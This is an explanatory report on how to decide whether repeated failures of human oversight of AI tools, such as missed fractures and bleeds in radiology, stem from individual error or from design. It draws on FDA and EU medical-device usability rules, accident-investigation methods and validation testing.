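# When repeated human oversight failures show that an AI system is defective

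## What do "user error" and "use error" mean?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning people to watch an AI system's output and to correct the output or stop the system when something goes wrong. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. It often fails because people overlook wrong outputs, or notice them and do not intervene (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026, *Keeping an Eye on AI*). When the same failure recurs, someone has to decide whether the supervisors did their job badly or the system gave them a job that people cannot do well. Engineers and regulators of medical devices have worked on that question for decades, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

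In one setting that Gaube and colleagues describe, a hospital runs an AI tool over CT scans of the head. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives each scan a probability of haemorrhage, and a radiologist reviews the result and decides what to do. Suppose the tool gives a low probability to a scan with a small bleed, the radiologist accepts it, and the patient goes home. An investigator can explain this in two ways. Perhaps the radiologist was careless or poorly trained, and a colleague in the same position would have seen the bleed. Or perhaps the tool had been right on the previous four hundred scans and showed only a number, without indicating where it was unreliable, and the radiologist had forty seconds to look. In that case, most colleagues would have missed the bleed too.

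Aviation faced the same choice in the 1940s, when "pilot error" was the usual label for an accident in which a pilot had moved the wrong lever. In 1947 Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, psychologists working for the US Army Air Forces, published an analysis of 460 errors in operating aircraft controls, based on pilots' own accounts. In about half, the pilot had mistaken one control for another, such as the landing gear for the flaps. The levers often looked alike and sat close together. The order of the throttle, propeller and mixture levers also differed between aircraft types, so a habit learned in one cockpit could cause an error in another. Fitts and Jones concluded that controls designed to suit people would eliminate a large share of these errors. Their data were limited because the accounts came from memory and nobody had counted the flights on which pilots used the same levers without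 trouble. Still, the analysis showed a pattern that an inquiry into one pilot could not have revealed, and it gave designers a reason to examine the cockpit before the pilot.

### FDA's definition

The most developed definition for medical devices is in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to manufacturers. It uses the term "use error" for an event that meets four conditions.

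The error is something the user did, or failed to do, that differed from what the manufacturer expected. A radiologist's failure to question a wrong score therefore counts. The manufacturer's expectation need not be realistic. If a company writes "the clinician must review every image" in its manual, every failure to do so counts as an error.

The result differed from what the user expected. The radiologist expected to send home a patient without a bleed.

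The result was "not caused solely by device failure". The word "solely" means that an event can be a use error even if the device contributed to it. If the image was on the screen and the radiologist passed it, both the tool and the person contributed, so the event counts as a use error. If the tool had dropped the scan from the radiologist's list, so that nobody could have looked at it, the device alone would account for the harm and there would be no use error.

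Finally, the result did or could cause harm, so near misses are included. FDA asks testers to record "close calls", in which a user slips but recovers in time.

None of these conditions depends on whether the user was at fault. FDA treats the clearest kind of fault separately, as abnormal use, which is an intentional act or omission that amounts to reckless use, violative use or sabotage and that the design of the user interface could not reasonably control. A radiologist who signs off scans without opening them acts deliberately, but the manufacturer cannot call this abnormal use if the software could easily have refused a signature until someone had opened the images. FDA lists bad habits that a manufacturer anticipated and could have designed against, but did not, among the ordinary hazards of use.

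### The usability standard and the reporting rules

Manufacturers also work to an international standard, IEC 62366-1. *Application of usability engineering to medical devices* (IEC, 2020) defines "normal use" as consisting of both correct use and use error, so manufacturers have to plan for mistakes as part of ordinary operation. Abnormal use is a deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and is beyond any further reasonable control through the interface. IEC's examples include deliberate disregard of safety information, but a supervisor who knowingly skips a required check falls into this category only if the manufacturer had no reasonable way left to prevent it.

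The EU's guidance on reporting device incidents stays close to the standard. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023) defines a use error as a user's action or inaction that leads to a result other than the one the user expected or the manufacturer intended. This is wider than FDA's definition because a departure from either party's expectation is enough and harm is not required. The same guidance gives off-label use, where a doctor makes a medical decision to use a device for another indication, as a possible example of abnormal use, so "abnormal" does not always mean blameworthy either.

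The older phrase "user error" survives in American law. *Medical Device Reporting* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021) requires manufacturers and hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have "caused or contributed to". Section 803.3 lists the causes this phrase covers: failure, malfunction, improper or inadequate design, manufacture, labelling, and user error. It does not define user error. Because user error is on the list, blaming the user does not exempt a death from reporting. *Medical Device Use-Safety* (Kaye and Crowley, 2000), FDA's earlier guidance, had already made this point. The reports go into MAUDE, FDA's public database of deaths, injuries and malfunctions in which someone suspects a device played a part. The regulation's list presents user error and inadequate design as if they were alternatives, although a bad design may have produced the error.

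Under European Union law, whether an error in using a medical device counts as an incident depends on its cause. Article 2(64) of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), as the Medical Device Coordination Group quotes it, defines an incident as any malfunction or deterioration in a device's characteristics or performance, "including use-error due to ergonomic features". Inadequate information from the manufacturer and undesirable side-effects also count. According to the group's guidance, errors caused by inattention, memory lapses or lack of knowledge are not incidents, although the manufacturer must still document them. Errors caused by the alarms, displays, menus or other features of the interface are incidents, and the manufacturer must report the serious ones to the authorities.

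That line is hard to draw. The radiologist's lapse after four hundred correct scores could be a failure of attention or a mismatch between the tool and the conditions in which people use it. The manufacturer decides first, and it has an obvious interest in the answer. The Medical Device Coordination Group limits the influence of that interest with two rules. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an event is reportable must report it, and it may not close a case as non-reportable until it has investigated and established the root cause of the error. Misdiagnosis and delayed diagnosis also count as harm, which matters for AI tools that never touch a patient.

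### Design-induced error and individual error

Many human factors specialists prefer "use error" because "user error" sounds like it blames a person. *Don't Blame the User*, a book chapter on usability testing, says people are tempted to blame the user because every use error involves one, and someone pressed the wrong button. But people now also make the opposite mistake of assuming that "use error" means the product is at fault.

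FDA has encouraged the confusion a little. In its checklist *Identifying and Understanding Medical Device Use Errors*, it tells readers that users' difficulties are usually the result of a poorly designed system. That may well be true, but it doesn't settle whether design is to blame in a particular case. *Medical Devices*, a study of 150 faults that US and UK regulators had reported, can't confirm FDA's claim, because it covered only reports of faulty devices. Over 70% of those faults arose at the design stage and fewer than 5% came mainly from faulty use, but the split between design and use could be different for a set of human errors.

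Two of FDA's examples, both from imagined validation tests, show how much use errors can differ. In a validation test, representative users try the final design under realistic conditions, performing every "critical task," FDA's term for a task that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not done. In one example, three participants start to purge an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. They say the options on the screen confused them, and two participants who made no error say the same. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and the error disappears. In the other example, several people skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger for a blood glucose test, although they have read the warning and know about the risk of infection. "That's just not how I do it," they say. FDA judges that further changes to the interface would be unlikely to help, and accepts the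 remaining risk because the meter's benefits outweigh it.

Both are use errors, but that term does not distinguish errors that could have been reduced without changing the people from errors that could not. The rest of this report therefore uses two narrower terms. A **design-induced error** is a use error that a feasible change to the interface, labelling, training or task would have prevented or made rarer. The error involving the confusing purge screen is a clear example. An **individual error** is a use error explained by the particular person, which comparable people in the same position would mostly not make. A clear example is a radiologist missing a bleed that nearly every colleague catches with the same tool, training and time.

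Some errors fit neither category, and others fit both. The skipped wipe fits neither, because several people skipped it and no feasible change would have stopped them. An error can fit both when a tired nurse misreads a small display that most nurses read correctly, but larger digits would have prevented the mistake. Proof of a personal lapse therefore does not rule out a fault in the design.

"Design" here also includes the choices of the **deployer**, the organisation that puts an AI system to use and sets its supervisors' workload, training and authority. In the CT case, the hospital set the forty seconds, not the software company. An error that more time or better training would have prevented is design-induced even if the software could not be improved.

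### Where a missed AI error belongs

An **oversight failure** occurs when a person supervising an AI system fails to notice, question, correct or stop an output or action that they were assigned to catch. Unlike the purge example, where the machine worked and the person made a slip, an oversight failure begins with the machine going wrong, and the person then fails to stop the consequences.

FDA's 2016 guidance contains a diagram of two overlapping circles, one for hazards from device failure and one for hazards from use. The overlap is for hazards related to both, though FDA says little about them. Kaye and Crowley had drawn an earlier version, and their examples of use-related hazards included misdiagnosis and failure to recognise and act on information from monitoring devices. If an AI tool scores a bleed as unlikely and the radiologist then misses it, the case belongs in the overlap because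 the harm required both failures.

An example shows why both matter. Suppose the tool misses bleeds in 50 of every 1,000 patients and the radiologists catch 30 of those, so 20 patients go home with a bleed. The radiologists' **miss rate**, the share of the AI's errors that supervisors fail to catch, is 20 out of 50, or 40%. Halving either the tool's errors or the miss rate would reduce the number sent home with a bleed to 10, provided the other stayed the same. A deployer can estimate the miss rate by placing known mistakes, called **seeded errors**, among the AI's outputs under safe conditions and counting how many the supervisors miss.

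The AI's mistake may not count as a device failure at all. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a malfunction is a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and the specifications include the claims on the label. A tool labeled as finding 95% of bleeds can miss one in twenty and still meet its specifications. On a narrow reading, the tool did not malfunction, and the only failure was the radiologist's. That would be strange, because the manufacturer knew the tool would make these errors and relied on a person to catch them. The better reading places the event in the overlap between device failure and use error whether or not the tool met its specifications, because a wrong output that someone has to catch is a source of harm either way.

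The two failures may also be linked. In another of FDA's hypothetical cases, a device has given repeated false alarms, so its user ignores a genuine warning that it is overheating. FDA's first suggested remedy is to reduce the false alarms, followed by changes to the manual and training. An accurate AI tool can do similar damage when a long run of correct answers leads people to stop checking. This is called **automation bias**, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking.

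### Three senses of "defective"

The claim that repeated oversight failures show a system is defective can mean three things, and evidence that is enough to establish one may fall well short of establishing another.

The weakest claim is that the system has a correctable design weakness, meaning that some feasible change would make the failures rarer. This is the engineer's sense, and it doesn't imply blame or illegality. FDA applies it before a device reaches the market. It expects validation tests to show no errors that could both cause serious harm and be eliminated or reduced by a design change.

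A ground for recall is a regulatory matter. A **recall** is a manufacturer's removal or correction of a marketed product that breaks the law or endangers health. It can consist of new instructions or a software update, without any product being returned. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group, the EU's broader category, the field safety corrective action, also includes advice on training and changes to software. Many design weaknesses never come near the threshold for a recall, and some recalls have nothing to do with design, such as when a well-designed product is contaminated at the factory.

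In liability law, a court decides whether a product is defective, usually when someone who was hurt claims compensation, using legal tests that differ between jurisdictions. Neither a regulator's recall nor an engineer's finding that a better screen was possible settles the question.

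## How can one error be traced to the person or to the design?

In an invented case, a radiologist nine hours into a ten-hour shift opens the X-ray of a patient who has fallen. An AI tool has already read the image and displays "no fracture". The radiologist looks, agrees and signs the report, and the patient goes home with a broken bone. Hospitals already use such tools. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* (Glinkowski, Kamiński and Obuchowicz, 2026) reports that the tools generally help readers miss fewer fractures, though the tools do worse on the spine and ribs than on hips and limbs.

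An investigator can ask four questions about the incident. Would a comparable radiologist have done the same? Was the information needed to catch the error visible in time? Would a feasible change have prevented it? Did the radiologist break a rule on purpose? The first and last questions come from methods for deciding whether an employee deserves blame, not whether a design needs changing, so their answers need careful interpretation.

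### The substitution test

Neil Johnston proposed the substitution test in 1995, in an article about blame and punishment in organisations, and the psychologist James Reason made it part of a wider method. In the version described in *Engineering a Safety Culture* (Reason, 1997), the investigator mentally replaces the person with someone from the same field who has comparable qualifications and experience, then asks whether the replacement would probably have behaved differently, given how events looked at the time. If not, Johnston argued, blaming the person only obscures faults in the system. Reason adds that colleagues can be asked whether they are sure they would not have made the same error or a similar one. Both questions reflect the view, stated in *Human error* (Reason, 2000), that "the best people" often make the worst mistakes and that the same circumstances can provoke similar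 errors in different people.

With an AI tool, an investigator can test the replacement instead of only imagining it. The hospital can slip the same X-ray, with the same AI reading attached, into other radiologists' ordinary worklists and see whether they miss the fracture too. They should see it late in their shifts. According to *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, fatigue is neither necessary nor sufficient for an error but makes one more likely, so a fresh colleague is not a fair comparison. Small panels are better at showing that an error is common than that it is rare. If seven out of ten colleagues miss the fracture, the problem is clearly not specific to one radiologist. If all ten see it, the true miss rate among such colleagues could still be as high as one in four, at 95% confidence.

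Published experiments give some idea of what to expect, but they disagree. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. A substitute of any seniority would probably have made the error too. The study was a simulation, and the suggestions were wrong on 12 of the last 40 images.

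*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* gives the opposite impression. The AI tool missed 37 of 567 fractures, and radiologists who could consult it caught all 37. This result may overstate how well the radiologists did. They and the tool disagreed in 144 cases and made 144 errors in total, so the data contain no case in which both were wrong. There may have been no such cases, but a study that checked only the disagreements would produce the same figures.

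A panel is still needed when one senior expert spots the fracture. *Behind Human Error*, a book on accidents in complex systems, describes how in 1796 the astronomer Maskelyne dismissed an assistant, Kinnebrook, whose observations did not match his own. Another astronomer, Bessel, later compared many observers and found that they all differed widely. The method required observers to combine what they heard from a pendulum clock with what they saw through a telescope, and astronomers eventually solved the problem by changing the method.

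Failing the test does not prove that the person is the whole explanation. Reason gives the example of a technician whose faulty wiring of a signal box contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster. A properly trained technician would have done the job differently, but this one was hardworking, largely self-taught and poorly supervised, and the inquiry found the underlying problems in the system. An investigator should therefore compare the radiologist first with colleagues who had the same training, and then with colleagues who had the training the job requires. If only the second group does better, the training is at fault.

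### The information test

Much of the information test comes from the accident researcher Sidney Dekker. In *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* (2017), he tells investigators to establish what data were available and then, as a separate step, what people noticed. People's goals, knowledge and the demands on their attention explain any difference between the two. The FDA distinguishes several kinds of failure in its 2016 guidance, which recognises that an interface can cause a user to fail to perceive, read, interpret, understand or act on information.

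An error can be traced to the design even when a warning signal was lit, if the signal was hard to see or people had no way to know what it required of them. After a commuter train passed a red light at Ladbroke Grove in London and hit an express, the crash was first blamed on driver error. That explanation lost credibility when it emerged that many drivers had passed the same signal at red in earlier years, and that their union had complained about how hard it was to see. Dekker also describes a business jet whose pilots "ignored" a warning light before violent oscillations killed seven passengers. The light had been on for four months. The remedy was to slow to below 260 knots, but no manual in the cockpit said so.

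In the X-ray case, the radiologist needed to know about the fracture and how far to trust the tool on this sort of image. A trained person may be able to see the fracture in the X-ray, but nobody can see there how far to trust the tool, so the radiologist depends on the manufacturer or the hospital for that information.

### The redesign test

The redesign test goes back to Fitts and Jones, who studied cockpit levers that were easy to confuse. In *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?*, Dekker concludes more generally that people can redesign the tools and tasks that lead to errors, so an investigator should ask what to redesign.

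Meeting the applicable standard does not settle whether an error should be traced to the person or to the design. Dekker's *Field Guide* recounts the crash of a Boeing 747 that tried to take off from a runway under construction. The closed runway still had the markings and lights of an open one, and pilots had complained about it for years. The head of the country's aviation administration replied that the signs and lights met international requirements, and blamed human error. Marking the runway as closed would still have been feasible.

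This test should not count a change that prevents the error under investigation but causes more errors elsewhere. Otherwise any product could fail it, because some change would have prevented almost any error. Switching off the AI, for example, would have stopped it from misleading the radiologist, but would also have brought back the errors it prevents. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* reports that seeing the AI's output led residents to abandon a correct diagnosis in 1.5% of cases, but to correct a wrong one in 4.1%. The average number of fractures missed fell from 129 to 100.

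The time a safeguard takes matters for a similar reason. Suppose a department reads 40,000 X-rays a year. Having a second radiologist spend two minutes on each would take about 1,300 hours a year, which the hospital would have to take from other patients. A second reading of only the 4,000 images on which the tool is weakest would take about 130 hours. An investigator could reasonably fault the hospital for rejecting the smaller scheme, but not for rejecting the larger one.

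FDA's guidance limits its own demands by extending the reasoning behind the skipped disinfectant wipe to any serious use error that the manufacturer shows it cannot practically reduce further. But the manufacturer cannot just promise to fix a known flaw in the next version, or offer extra training without data showing that the training works. An investigator should apply the same standard of proof to a proposed redesign and require evidence that it would probably have prevented the error, at a reasonable cost and with the knowledge available at the time.

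A related test considers what would have happened without the AI. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) calls a bad outcome "avoidable" if it would not have occurred with a human deciding alone, and "inevitable" if it would have occurred anyway. This helps establish whether the tool made the radiologist worse. The paper also assigns ultimate responsibility for inevitable outcomes to the human, but that conclusion is hasty. If no radiologist could have seen the fracture, with or without the tool, nobody on the ward has made an error.

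### The intention test

Reason's method sorts errors by what the person meant to do. An unintended action is a slip or a lapse, such as clicking the wrong button or forgetting to open the second view. If the radiologist acted as planned but the plan was wrong, the error is a mistake, such as accepting the AI's reading after an honest look at the image. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, such as signing the report without opening the image. Sabotage also requires intent to cause the harm.

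When someone violates a procedure, Reason still asks whether it was available, workable, intelligible and correct. Dekker's account of the ValuJet crash in Florida shows why. Mechanics had not put shipping caps on the oxygen generators that later caught fire on board, and prosecutors brought charges. But the instructions required the mechanics to distinguish "expired" canisters from "expended" ones, and the hangar had no caps to fit. Reason calls breaking an unworkable rule a system-induced violation. Even breaking a workable rule is not necessarily abnormal use as FDA uses the term.

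Investigators disagree about when to ask about intention. The British health service's 2004 Incident Decision Tree, reproduced in a hospital's *Guidelines for the Conduct of Formal Investigations*, began with deliberate harm and ended with the substitution test. NHS England's 2025 *Being fair tool* puts the substitution test first, and managers may use the tool only once a review of the wider system has begun. The newer order suits AI oversight better because most people who accept a wrong AI output meant to do their job, and an inquiry that starts with their motives may never examine what the screen showed them.

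### Root cause analysis, step by step

These tests need facts to work on. Michael Wiklund, Andrea Dwyer and Erin Davis, human factors specialists who wrote a book on the subject, collect them in seven steps. Davis (2023), in *The HFR&D Process for Conducting Root Cause Analysis*, explains each one:

1. Define the use error. The analyst records the sequence of events and the exact failure. For the X-ray, that includes which views the radiologist opened, for how long, and whether the AI's reading was already on the screen.
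2. Write down provisional causes, and expect to challenge them later.
3. Study the user's own account of what they looked at, how they decided and what confused them.
4. Inspect the interface for design flaws, using established design principles and reference standards.
5. Consider other contributing factors, including the setting. If a paramedic misreads a heart rate because of glare, the cause may be that nobody designed the screen for outdoor use.
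6. Test the candidate causes against one another and settle on a final hypothesis.
7. Report the causes, with a short description of each.

The second step is to look for other causes after finding a plausible one. In *Root Cause Analysis Process*, Wiklund, Dwyer and Davis imagine a nurse who reads "63" on a monitor that displays "68". The digits are less than half the height that people need at that distance, which seems to explain the error. Wiklund and colleagues still ask whether other causes acted in combination with the small digits.

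Davis wrote the steps for usability tests, where the other participants show whether an error is common. After a real incident in a hospital, there is only one radiologist to study, so the investigator has to add the substitution test. The interview is also weaker evidence, because the radiologist now knows about the fracture. FDA warns that even in a test, users may not notice their own errors, and the reasons they give may differ from those an observer presumed.

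In an oversight case, the first step must also establish whether catching the error was the radiologist's job. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same rule to software, arguing that a checker with no duty to verify something should not be held responsible for a problem merely because it could have caught it.

Fontanazza's *Medical Device Use Error* reports a webinar in which Wiklund estimated that the user is solely responsible in one instance in a hundred. This is a practitioner's estimate, and the article gives no count of cases behind it. Wiklund worked for a consultancy that examines device interfaces, and the errors that reach such a firm may not be typical. Because the estimate covers only users who are solely responsible, the user and the design may both have contributed in many of the remaining cases. Reason's suggestion that perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts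 are blameless also rests on experience, but it addresses a different question, since a blameless error need not have a design remedy.

### Three versions of the missed fracture

Suppose first that a wrist X-ray shows a break plainly on both views. The tool displays "no fracture, low confidence", and the radiologist has the usual amount of time but misses the break. The hospital gives the image and the AI's reading to ten colleagues near the end of their shifts, and nine see the break. The radiologist opened both views, meant to read them properly and cannot explain the miss, so there was no violation. The investigator finds no practical change that would have helped, because the screen already showed the tool's low confidence. The miss was therefore an individual error, but not misconduct, and one of the ten colleagues made it too.

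Suppose instead that the radiologist misses a fracture on an X-ray of the neck. Glinkowski and colleagues report that AI tools are less sensitive than attending radiologists to fractures there. The manufacturer disclosed this weakness in the manual, but the screen displays the same "no fracture" as it would for a wrist. Seven of the ten colleagues accept that answer, while eight of another ten find the break when they read the image without it. The break was visible in the image, but the screen left out the reason to distrust the tool. Adding a caution to neck images or withholding the AI reading would have been a small change, and the second group's results are evidence that withholding it would have worked. The radiologist made an honest mistake, and the error is design-induced.

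In the last version, the manufacturer has added the caution and advises a second reading of every neck image. But the hospital has cut the evening rota from two radiologists to one, who has two hours left to read 90 images, or 80 seconds for each. Colleagues with a normal workload heed the caution and find the break, while those with the same queue mostly miss it. Both groups have the same tool, image and level of training, so the workload explains the difference. The hospital could have kept the second radiologist or left the non-urgent images until morning. The error is still design-induced, because the task is part of the design, but the fault lies in the deployer's staffing and new software would not fix it. Even if the radiologist knowingly skipped the second reading, the violation was system-induced, because nobody else was on duty to do it.

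### Hindsight and multiple causes

Anyone who investigates the X-ray already knows that it contains a fracture. This knowledge leads to hindsight bias, the tendency to exaggerate what people could have anticipated. *Behind Human Error* describes a related effect, in which people judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly. Warning them about the effect does not remove it. After an automated airliner crashed short of a runway in India, its manufacturer remarked that the crew "should have known" which descent mode they were in. By then, everyone knew that the mode mattered.

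Hindsight weakens the substitution test in particular, because colleagues who know the outcome will easily believe they would have seen the break. Slipping the image into ordinary worklists without comment helps prevent this. Hindsight can be just as unfair to designers, since once a patient has been hurt, the missing caution seems as obvious as the missed fracture. The best protection is evidence from before the incident, such as the manufacturer's risk analysis, earlier complaints or a rejected request for more staff. Hindsight played no part in the drivers' complaints at Ladbroke Grove or the pilots' complaints about the closed runway.

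Dekker's deeper objection is that saying what would have prevented an accident does not explain why people acted as they did, although it can help in recommending countermeasures. The objection is fair. The redesign test identifies something worth changing, but the investigator still has to reconstruct what the radiologist saw and was trying to do.

He also argues that accidents have no single root cause. They result from several factors that are each necessary but sufficient only in combination. In the last version of the case, the patient would probably have been treated if the tool had been right, if the rota had been full, or if the radiologist had looked at the image for longer. All three are causes, and nothing in the facts makes one of them the real cause. A useful finding therefore lists each cause and who could have changed it. It should also include how strong the evidence is for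 each, since a single incident can rarely show how often the same combination will recur.

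## What does a usability validation test prove?

In a usability validation test, a manufacturer has at least fifteen people attempt the same critical tasks with the finished device before it goes on sale, whereas an accident investigator usually has one case to study. If several participants make the same error, it is probably not peculiar to one person, and the testers can ask each of them how it happened. A test in which nobody makes a serious error is weaker evidence, because errors could still be common among the thousands of people who later use the device.

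FDA reissued its 2016 guidance on these tests in August 2026. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) describes the revision as a clarification that does not change what the agency expects from validation testing. The human factors firm Research Collective notes that some definitions did change. The definition of abnormal use is now close to IEC's and no longer mentions recklessness or sabotage.

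### Choosing the tasks

The manufacturer starts by listing every step of using the device. For a blood glucose meter, FDA lists seven: the user inserts a test strip, pricks a finger, applies the blood, waits, reads the value, interprets it and decides what to do. For each step, the manufacturer works out which errors users might make, what harm could follow and how to prevent it. Complaint files, MAUDE reports and trials of early prototypes all help, because users often make errors that the analysts didn't expect.

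A step is a critical task if an error in it could cause serious harm, however unlikely the error seems. FDA relies on severity because the probability of a use error is very hard to determine. Harm includes compromised medical care, so a missed diagnosis counts. Questioning a wrong score is therefore a critical task for the radiologist in the CT example, who may see one only once in several weeks but could send a patient home with a bleed by failing to question it.

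What the test proves depends largely on how the manufacturer words that task. If the task is "read the probability score", participants can pass by reading a number correctly, and the testers may never show them a wrong one. The test has to include a scan that the tool got wrong if the task is "recognise a wrong score".

### Running the test

FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Groups are distinct if they do different tasks with the device, or if their characteristics would probably affect how they use it. A tool for both radiologists and emergency doctors would need at least 30 participants. Junior and senior radiologists should arguably be tested separately too, since wrong suggestions misled the inexperienced readers far more often in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The manufacturer's employees may take part only in rare cases,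 such as when all the users are its service staff.

Participants use the final design, with the labels and instructions that buyers will get. Conditions must be realistic enough for the results to apply to ordinary use, so testers add dim lighting, competing alarms or distractions where these could affect performance. A realistic test of the CT tool would give participants a queue of other scans and about forty seconds for each.

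Test participants' training has to match what real users will receive, which may be none. After any training, testers wait before starting the test, because people forget some of what they learn. An hour is sometimes enough, but FDA considers a day or more appropriate in other cases.

During the tasks, the testers do not intervene. They may leave the manual on the table but may not tell anyone to open it. They are also not allowed to ask participants to think aloud. Thinking aloud is useful with early prototypes, but it does not reflect how people use a device in practice. It could seriously distort a test of an AI tool, since a radiologist who has to explain why a score looks right may check it more carefully than usual.

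Observers record use errors, repeated attempts, apparent confusion and close calls. A radiologist who accepts a wrong score, hesitates and reopens the scan before signing has had a close call. Some critical knowledge does not show in behaviour, so testers ask about it afterwards with neutral, open questions, such as "Which kinds of scan does the tool handle badly?"

After participants finish the tasks, an interviewer asks them about the device in general and then about each error: "What happened? How did that happen?" People who made no errors often point out something confusing that could have caused one. The FDA wants both observations and interviews because either can mislead on its own.

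Sometimes the test causes the error. In one of FDA's hypothetical cases, a participant doesn't check a component's expiry date because it never occurred to them that the testers might supply an expired one. The manufacturer may call this a "test artifact" and leave the design unchanged. But if it attributes many errors to the test in this way, the test was probably too artificial and may need repeating.

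### Why fifteen people?

The number comes from a 2003 study by Faulkner, which FDA summarises. Faulkner collected data from 60 people, with varying levels of computer experience, who used the same software. Faulkner then took 100 samples of each size and calculated how many of the known usability problems the people in each sample had found.

| Participants | Share found by the worst sample | Average share found |
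|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 86% |
| 10 | 82% | 95% |
| 15 | 90% | 97% |
| 20 | 95% | 98% |
| 30 | 97% | 99% |

Going from 15 participants to 30 raised the share of usability problems found by less than two percentage points on average, so 15 became FDA's practical minimum. Some types of device may need more.

Faulkner's result of 97% of problems found by 15 people cannot be assumed to hold for every medical device. Faulkner studied one piece of software, and the percentages leave out any problem that nobody in the study met. A problem affecting 1% of users had only a 45% chance of appearing among 60 people. FDA also warns that published sample-size estimates assume every participant is equally likely to meet a given problem, which is not true of real users.

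If a particular usability problem affects a share *p* of users, the probability that at least one of *n* randomly chosen participants will encounter it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 15 participants, that probability is 79% if the problem affects one user in ten, but only 14% if it affects one in a hundred.

By the same formula, if none of the 15 participants makes an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 18%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about one test in twenty would produce no errors. To lower the limit to 1%, a manufacturer would need to test 299 participants and see no errors.

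The FDA describes usability validation testing as primarily qualitative and sets no acceptable error rate. Testers try to identify which part of the interface was involved in each error and why it caused trouble.

### When an error calls for a redesign

Because there is no acceptable error rate, a single error can be enough to justify a design change. In another of FDA's examples, a user means to pause an alarm but turns it off permanently. The symbol is labeled "silence", which has meant different things on different equipment. A missed alarm could kill someone, so the suggested remedies are to stop using the word and to add a confirmation step before the alarm is permanently turned off.

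In the infusion purge example, observers saw three people make the error but couldn't tell why until interviews showed that the screen was confusing. The interviews also produced suggestions for improving it. After the redesign, a new test produced no errors on that task, no reports of confusion and no new problems.

Because the retest was clean, the redesign probably helped, although some errors could remain. FDA does not give the number of participants, but suppose each test had 15 and the original error rate was 20%. If the redesign had made no difference, the chance of a clean retest would be about 4%. The interviews strengthen this conclusion because the manufacturer changed the feature that users had named as the cause.

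Skipping the disinfectant wipe was also a repeated error, but the interviews showed that it came from habit. FDA accepts the remaining risk in that example partly because it assumes another interface change would be unlikely to help. A real manufacturer would need to support that assumption. It could, for instance, try packing the wipe around the lancet so that people had to pick up the wipe first.

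Repeated oversight failures alone do not prove that an AI system is defective, and a supervisor's habits need scrutiny too. Suppose several radiologists say, "I don't look twice when the tool says it's clear." They may have learned to make that choice from the tool's long run of correct answers. The manufacturer could hide the tool's score until the radiologist has recorded an independent reading, then test whether radiologists catch more errors. If they do, the tool's design induced the original errors.

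### The order of remedies

FDA follows the risk management standard ISO 14971, which ranks remedies by how well they usually work:

1. Make the design itself safer, for example by using connectors that fit only the correct port.
2. Add protective measures, such as interlocks, alerts and warning screens.
3. Give people information, through instructions, warnings and training.

Information comes last because people have to remember it or look it up, and they may forget their training or not have the manual nearby. In a hypothetical example, a dialysis machine user connects the fresh and used fluid to each other's ports because the containers look alike and the connectors are identical. The manufacturer can make this error impossible by making the connectors incompatible, and FDA lists no further validation test for that remedy. If it only makes the labels more distinctive, it has to test whether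 users still make the error.

Automating an error-prone task also counts as safer design. With AI, though, automation often leaves a person responsible for catching the machine's errors. The CT tool may reduce how many bleeds radiologists overlook while creating a new critical task, noticing when its score is wrong. FDA expects manufacturers to test whether a remedy introduces new hazards, so this task belongs in the test too.

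Participants in a validation test have already had the training that real users would get. If they still make serious errors, no one knows whether more training would help until someone tests it. FDA therefore wants data to support a manufacturer's claim that more training or rewritten instructions will fix the problem. The new test can be limited to the tasks that the change affects. A hospital that responds to a series of missed AI errors by emailing its radiologists a reminder has even less reason to expect improvement, since a reminder is the weakest type of remedy and the hospital has no evidence that it works.

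### What manufacturers send to FDA

A manufacturer may run a validation test without having to send FDA the results. In a Federal Register notice of 29 May 2026, FDA (2026) announced final guidance on the human factors information that should accompany an application to market a device. It complements the older guidance on testing and took effect on 1 August. Agency staff explained the steps at a public meeting in July, transcribed in FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026):

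- **Decision Point A:** Is this a change to an authorised device, or a new device that can rely on the human factors work for a similar interface the manufacturer already sells? If so, go to B. Otherwise, go to C.
- **Decision Point B:** Does the change affect the interface, users, uses, environment, training or labelling? If not, a conclusion and a short summary are enough (Category 1).
- **Decision Point C:** Does a new device have any critical tasks, or does the change add or affect any? If not, the manufacturer explains why (Category 2).
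- **Decision Point D:** Should FDA see new validation test results, given the interface's history of use, its complexity and the adequacy of existing safeguards? If not, the manufacturer gives its reasons (Category 2). If so, it submits a full report with the results (Category 3).

Lenz (2026) explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* that Decision Point D is the main change from the 2022 draft. Under the draft, a "yes" at Decision Point C led straight to a full report. Now a new single-use blood lancet can stay in Category 2 even though using it involves critical tasks, because it is simple and similar to lancets already on sale. An implanted infusion pump falls into Category 3 if its programmer changes from a monochrome screen to a colour touchscreen, because its interface is complex and has a history of use errors.

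Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* that when a change affects critical tasks on an existing device, manufacturers can offer a rationale instead of a new test. The rationale should include objective evidence that the safeguards still work. Lenz also advises companies to have their test results ready, because reviewers may ask for them anyway.

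The categories affect only what a manufacturer submits to FDA. At the July meeting, FDA's Andrea Fiala confirmed that they do not determine how a manufacturer should test. FDA may therefore have permitted a device's sale without reviewing a validation test, and the manufacturer may have run one even if its submission contains no test results.

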